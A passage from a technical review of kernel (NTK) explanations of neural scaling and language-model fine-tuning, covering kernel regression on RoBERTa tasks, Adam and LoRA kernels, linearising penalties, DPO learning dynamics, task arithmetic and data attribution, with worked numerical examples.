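The link between low spectral position and lower loss has not been shown to be causal. A model that has fitted more of the strong patterns will have both a lower loss and a larger share of its remaining error in the tail, so its low spectral position could be a result of fitting those patterns. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared models trained with equal compute, spectral position rose and fell with test loss, which fits either explanation. They say a definitive account would need controlled interventions, such as holding spectral position fixed during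 training. Comparing small and large models at the same loss would also help.

### What the tail means for low-rank summaries

If late progress comes from the tail, a summary can keep nearly all of a kernel's trace and still lose much of what the network learns. The table uses the earlier power laws, again with γ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, which are close to the values Wei and colleagues estimated for Fashion-MNIST.

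| Modes kept | Share of the trace | Share of the target left out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 5.6% |

Going from ten thousand modes to a million adds less than 1% of the trace but captures more than half of the part of the target that the first ten thousand miss. A low-rank summary may therefore describe what models of different sizes have in common better than why the larger ones are more accurate.

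### Can any theory predict the exponents in advance?

A fixed kernel largely predicts both test error and scaling laws, given enough data to estimate γ and δ. For realistic networks, Simon and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no framework could reliably predict the exponents from the dataset and architecture alone, though they mention recent progress by Cagnetta and colleagues. They add that the exponents may depend on the architecture and optimiser, in which case a theory based only on the data would not be enough.

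Two later papers do not change this assessment. In August 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote that it was still an open question how feature learning fits into kernel explanations of scaling. Their measure tracks a training run but does not predict its scaling exponent.

*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, May 2026) comes closer to a practical forecast. It reports that a spectrum measured early in training can predict which batch size will need the fewest tokens to reach a target loss. The spectrum is that of the covariance of a late layer's activations, which has the same non-zero eigenvalues as that layer's centred feature kernel, up to a constant factor. Runs in which the tail of this spectrum fell more steeply needed more tokens. The rank correlation between steepness and tokens needed averaged 0.97 within families of 12-layer models and 0.95 within families of 36- and 48-layer models,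 the largest of which had 3.57 billion weights.

The evidence is weaker for the larger models because the 36-layer experiments compared only four batch sizes, and four items fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. The signal was also weak or inconsistent in early and middle layers. The method ranks training runs that have already started and gives no scaling exponent, but it could save compute by identifying inefficient batch sizes before a run finishes.

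## Does the kernel predict what fine-tuning does to a language model?

Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Among large networks, this is the case where a fixed kernel is most likely to predict training well. The kernel at the pretrained weights already contains learned features, unlike the kernel of a randomly initialised network. The weights may also need to change only a little, because the pretrained network often nearly solves the new task.

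When fine-tuning has to change a network's function only slightly, the kernel can stay nearly constant even if the network is tiny. Suppose pretraining has left the two-weight network with w₁ = w₂ = 1, so its slope is 1 and w₁² + w₂² is 2. Learning a slope of 1.1 raises this sum by 10%, to 2.2, while learning a slope of 3 triples it to 6.

### Kernel regression on 14 language tasks

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, compared fine-tuning with kernel regression that used the NTK at the pretrained weights. They tested 14 tasks on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that was pretrained to fill in missing words. For each task, they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per label and five with 64. The table gives average accuracy for some of the tasks, with 64 examples per label and SGD.

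| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Positive or negative review (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Kernel regression came within 4 points of fine-tuning, or beat it, on 10 of the 14 tasks. On the other four it fell short by 5.5 to 15.4 points.

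Two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways, so Malladi and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning was nearly linear. They measured how much of the improvement from fine-tuning the linearised network reproduced, and how much the kernel changed. By their criteria, kernel regression consistently solved 12 tasks, and fine-tuning behaved like training with a fixed kernel on 8 of those.

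The thresholds were chosen by hand and are generous. The linearised network had to reproduce only half of the improvement. The kernel counted as fixed if its average relative change was below 2, so a kernel whose entries had all doubled would pass. The result therefore supports only a rough linear description of many small fine-tuning runs.

### Why the prompt matters

One way to fine-tune a language model for classification is to add a new output layer. Another is to add a prompt to the input, such as "It was ___" after a review, and compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The prompt turns the task into the kind of problem the model was pretrained on.

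Kernel regression worked much better with prompts. Without a prompt, it trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 points on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points. Malladi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They assume that pretrained models solve the prompted task better as they get wider, so that the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs goes to zero. Under this assumption, they prove that fine-tuning a wide enough model barely changes its kernel. A new output layer breaks the assumption because its initial errors don't vanish with width.

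Poor prompts may also explain some of the failures. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, and the one for SNLI put "Maybe" between two sentences, which is often ungrammatical. But before fine-tuning, the pretrained model performed much better than chance on SNLI, where the kernel did badly, and close to chance on RTE, where the kernel did well. Malladi and colleagues have no explanation for this pattern.

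### Adam and low-rank adaptation

Practitioners usually fine-tune language models with Adam. Since its early steps move every weight by roughly the same amount, the ordinary NTK predicts the wrong change in the outputs. For early training with a small learning rate, Malladi and colleagues derive a kernel from the signs of the gradient's entries:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)).

In the original two-weight network, the gradients for inputs 1 and 2 are (2, 1) and (4, 2), and both have the signs (1, 1). The new kernel has rows (3, 3) and (6, 6), whereas the NTK has rows (5, 10) and (10, 20). Under the new kernel, a step on input 2 therefore moves the outputs by the same amount as a step on input 1.

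This kernel is not symmetric, which makes regression harder. A version that takes the signs of both gradients gave similar results on most tasks, but on TREC with 64 examples per label it reached 82.0% accuracy, against 21.0% for the asymmetric kernel. Fine-tuning with Adam reached 92.6%.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains fewer weights by freezing each chosen weight matrix W and adding a product BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 8, it trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. B starts random and A starts at zero, so the model's outputs are unchanged at first. At this starting point, the gradient for A is BᵀG, where G is the gradient for W, and the gradient for B is zero.

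LoRA's initial kernel is computed from randomly projected gradients. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning of the same matrices, because random projection approximately preserves inner products. If full fine-tuning behaves as its kernel predicts, LoRA should give similar results. It did on several tasks in their tests with SGD.

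A rank of 8 is small for this argument, because the typical error in an inner product for one weight matrix can be as large as half the product of the two gradients' lengths (√(2/8) = 1/2). Errors from different matrices are independent and partly cancel, so the approximation is better when LoRA is applied to many layers.

### A penalty that keeps fine-tuning nearly linear

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add the penalty (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the loss to pull the weights w back towards their pretrained values w₀. In practice, they apply the pull only when moving back would not increase the loss on the new task.

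With squared loss and very small steps, they bound the gap between the network's outputs and those of a linearised model after time t:

gap ≤ 2L²E₀(1 + 4L′E₀/λ)(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

E₀ is the size of the initial error, L limits how fast the outputs change as the weights move, and L′ does the same for the Jacobian. The table sets all three to 1.

| Penalty λ | Bound at time 0.1 | Bound at time 1 | Bound at time 10 |
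|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.7 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 28 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 2.1 | 21 |

The penalty improves the guarantee for long runs but weakens it for short ones. The bound also keeps growing with time, however strong the penalty is. One reason is that the linearised model in the proof trains without the penalty, so it can fit the new data while a strong penalty limits how well the real network can.

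The experiments used LoRA on RoBERTa-base, with cross-entropy loss and a variant of Adam. On SST-2, the results were as follows.

| Penalty λ | Distance the weights moved | Gap from the linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Strong penalties brought the network closer to its linearised version. But at the most accurate setting, the gap was larger than with no penalty. On CoLA, the grammaticality dataset, a penalty of 10 reduced the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 with almost no loss of accuracy.

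Rahimi Afzal and colleagues say their analysis covers only fine-tuning with the penalty, and they leave ordinary fine-tuning to future work. The paper therefore does not establish that ordinary fine-tuning is linear, despite its title.

In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) prove without a penalty that a wide enough transformer stays close to its linearised version during fine-tuning. The error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the embedding dimension (the length of the vector that represents each token). They also don't assume that the pretrained model nearly solves the new task. However, the proof covers regression with a non-standard scaling of attention, and the form of the limiting kernel depends on the architecture, not the training data. The theory therefore seems to leave out the learned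 features that make the pretrained kernel useful.

### Can the spectrum predict performance?

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tested whether the kernel's condition number, measured before fine-tuning, predicts the result. The condition number is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, after adding 0.0001 to both. They computed it from 32 training examples. For the Yelp review dataset, this took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. The table gives results for LoRA applied to one type of attention weight in three layers.

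| Dataset | Condition number | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 | 73.3% |
| SST-2 | 451 | 83.6% |
| Yelp | 39 | 88.2% |
| IMDb | 9.6 | 89.5% |

The order is perfect, but there are only four datasets. The condition number was much less useful for choosing which weights to train. On IMDb, four choices of weights had condition numbers from 9.6 to 5,899, but all four gave accuracies between 89.49% and 89.56%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues did not adjust the added constant, so they consider such comparisons unfair when the type or number of trained weights differs.

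A more basic problem is that the condition number, like the rank measures, ignores the labels. The theory behind it is also weak here. The largest eigenvalue sets a lower limit on the training error, and the smallest sets an upper limit. The smallest was usually close to zero, so the upper limit was close to the error from always predicting zero. The condition number may therefore reflect differences between these datasets that happen to correlate with difficulty.

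### Which answers become more likely?

A one-step account needs weaker assumptions, because it uses the kernel at the current weights. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use one to study how training on one answer changes the probabilities of others. For a single token, the change in the log probabilities is approximately

Δ log π = −ηAKG.

- G is the model's probability for each token, minus 1 for the correct token.
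- K is the block of the NTK that links the logits for the training example to the logits for the example of interest.
- A subtracts the average change in the logits, weighted by probability, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.

Suppose a model chooses between a training answer, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated answer. K has 1 on its diagonal, 0.8 between the training answer and the paraphrase, and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the change in log probability, divided by the learning rate, at an early and a late stage of training.

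| Answer | Early probability | Early change | Late probability | Late change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training answer | 0.20 | +0.78 | 0.78 | +0.02 |
| Paraphrase | 0.20 | +0.58 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Unrelated answer | 0.60 | −0.46 | 0.05 | −0.11 |

At first, the paraphrase becomes more probable because it is similar to the training answer. Later, the training answer's probability has little room to rise, and the paraphrase loses more to competition for probability than it gains from the similarity.

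Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), reports the same pattern in real models. Ren fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, and tracked the likelihood of 14 types of answer to 500 of the training questions. Paraphrases became more likely and then less likely, while ungrammatical answers became steadily less likely.

Answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, even though they did not fit the question. The thesis hypothesizes that this could cause some hallucinations, in which a model reuses a phrase from one context in another where it is false. The experiments support the predicted directions of change, but they do not test whether a kernel can predict the exact probabilities at the end of training.

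### Training a model away from an answer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If DPO runs for too long, even the preferred answers can become less likely. A 2 × 2 gram matrix shows how this can happen. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of the two answers' log probabilities. A DPO step moves the weights along g₊ − g₋, so the preferred answer's log probability changes in proportion to

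‖g₊‖² − g₊ · g₋.

Suppose the log-probability gradients of a chosen and a rejected answer have a Gram matrix with rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). A small gradient step that widens the margin between the two log-probabilities changes the chosen answer's log-probability roughly in proportion to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the rejected answer's in proportion to 1.5 − 4 = −2.5. The margin grows as intended, but both answers become less likely.

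Ren and Sutherland attribute the lost probability to what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose three answers have probabilities 0.7, 0.29 and 0.01, and K is the identity matrix. A step that only pushes down the third answer changes the log probabilities by +0.14, −0.27 and −1.55 per unit of learning rate. The most likely answer becomes more likely, and the middle one becomes less likely even though the step did not target it.

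*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains the effect through the modes of the curvature. A gradient descent step normally multiplies the error in each mode by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ here is the mode's eigenvalue. Reversing the gradient changes this factor to 1 + ηλ, so the error grows fastest in the modes with the largest eigenvalues. As a remedy, the paper proposes an optimiser that penalises high curvature.

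### Adding and subtracting fine-tuning changes

Task arithmetic edits a model by adding or subtracting task vectors, which are the changes in weights from fine-tuning. Adding two task vectors should give the model both skills, and subtracting one should remove that skill.

The effects of separate weight changes on the outputs add exactly in a linearised network, but may not in a real one. If the two-weight network starts at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, adding 1 to the first weight raises its slope by 2, and adding 1 to the second raises it by 1. Making both changes raises it by 4, not 3.

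Even in a linearised network, adding one task's vector can change the outputs on another task's data. If J₁ is the Jacobian on task 1's data, adding task 2's vector τ changes the outputs on that data by J₁τ. When τ comes from gradient descent on the linearised network, it is a linear combination of the output gradients on task 2's examples, so J₁τ depends on the NTK entries between the two tasks' examples. If these entries are all zero, the tasks don't interfere.

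*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) penalises this disturbance during fine-tuning. The disturbance's squared length is τᵀJ₁ᵀJ₁τ, so once J₁ᵀJ₁ has been computed, training on task 2 no longer requires task 1's data. For a single 768 × 768 layer, J₁ᵀJ₁ has about 350 billion entries, so the paper approximates it with two 768 × 768 matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its gradients. It reports better results than earlier methods for both adding and subtracting skills.

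Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic works better when the network is linearised during both fine-tuning and use. This is indirect evidence that ordinary fine-tuning is not fully linear, since linearising the network would otherwise make no difference.

### Estimating the effect of a training example

Data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining without each example would take far too much computation, but with a fixed kernel we can just leave out the example's row and column and repeat the regression.

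Suppose two training examples both have target 1 and have similarity 0.5 to each other, and a new input has similarity 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second. Each input has similarity 1 to itself, and the network initially outputs zero for all three.

| Training examples used | Prediction for the new input |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.93 |
| Only the second | 0.60 |
| Only the first | 0.80 |

Removing the first example lowers the prediction by 0.33, and removing the second lowers it by 0.13. The second example matters less than its similarity of 0.6 might suggest, because the first supplies much of the same information.

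TRAK and related methods apply this kind of approximation to large networks, using random projection to reduce the dimension of the gradients. Simon and colleagues count data attribution among the areas where theory has already led to practical methods. Testing an attribution method means removing training examples, retraining, and comparing the actual change with the predicted one. A kernel that closely matches a trained classifier, like the one Engel and colleagues built, would not necessarily pass this test.

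### Where the approximation becomes unreliable

A high learning rate can take fine-tuning out of the linear regime even when the kernel suits the task. On AG News, kernel regression matched fine-tuning with Adam, but the fine-tuning runs did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues attribute the nonlinearity to their learning-rate search, which favoured a larger rate.

Long training is particularly a problem for the Adam kernel, because its derivation covers only the early stage. Malladi and colleagues cite Littwin and Yang's result that no kernel can describe Adam's later training in general when batches are large. Their own experiments also used few examples and a single small model, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning a much larger model on many thousands of examples.

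In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training answers, so the data changes along with the weights, and even a constant kernel would not determine the course of training in advance. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) nevertheless applies the one-step formula to models that process both images and text. It assumes that the relative influence of examples on one another stays roughly the same as in pretraining, because reinforcement learning takes far fewer steps than pretraining. The paper calls this a reasonable hypothesis and cites Ren and Sutherland, who checked a similar assumption for language model fine-tuning.
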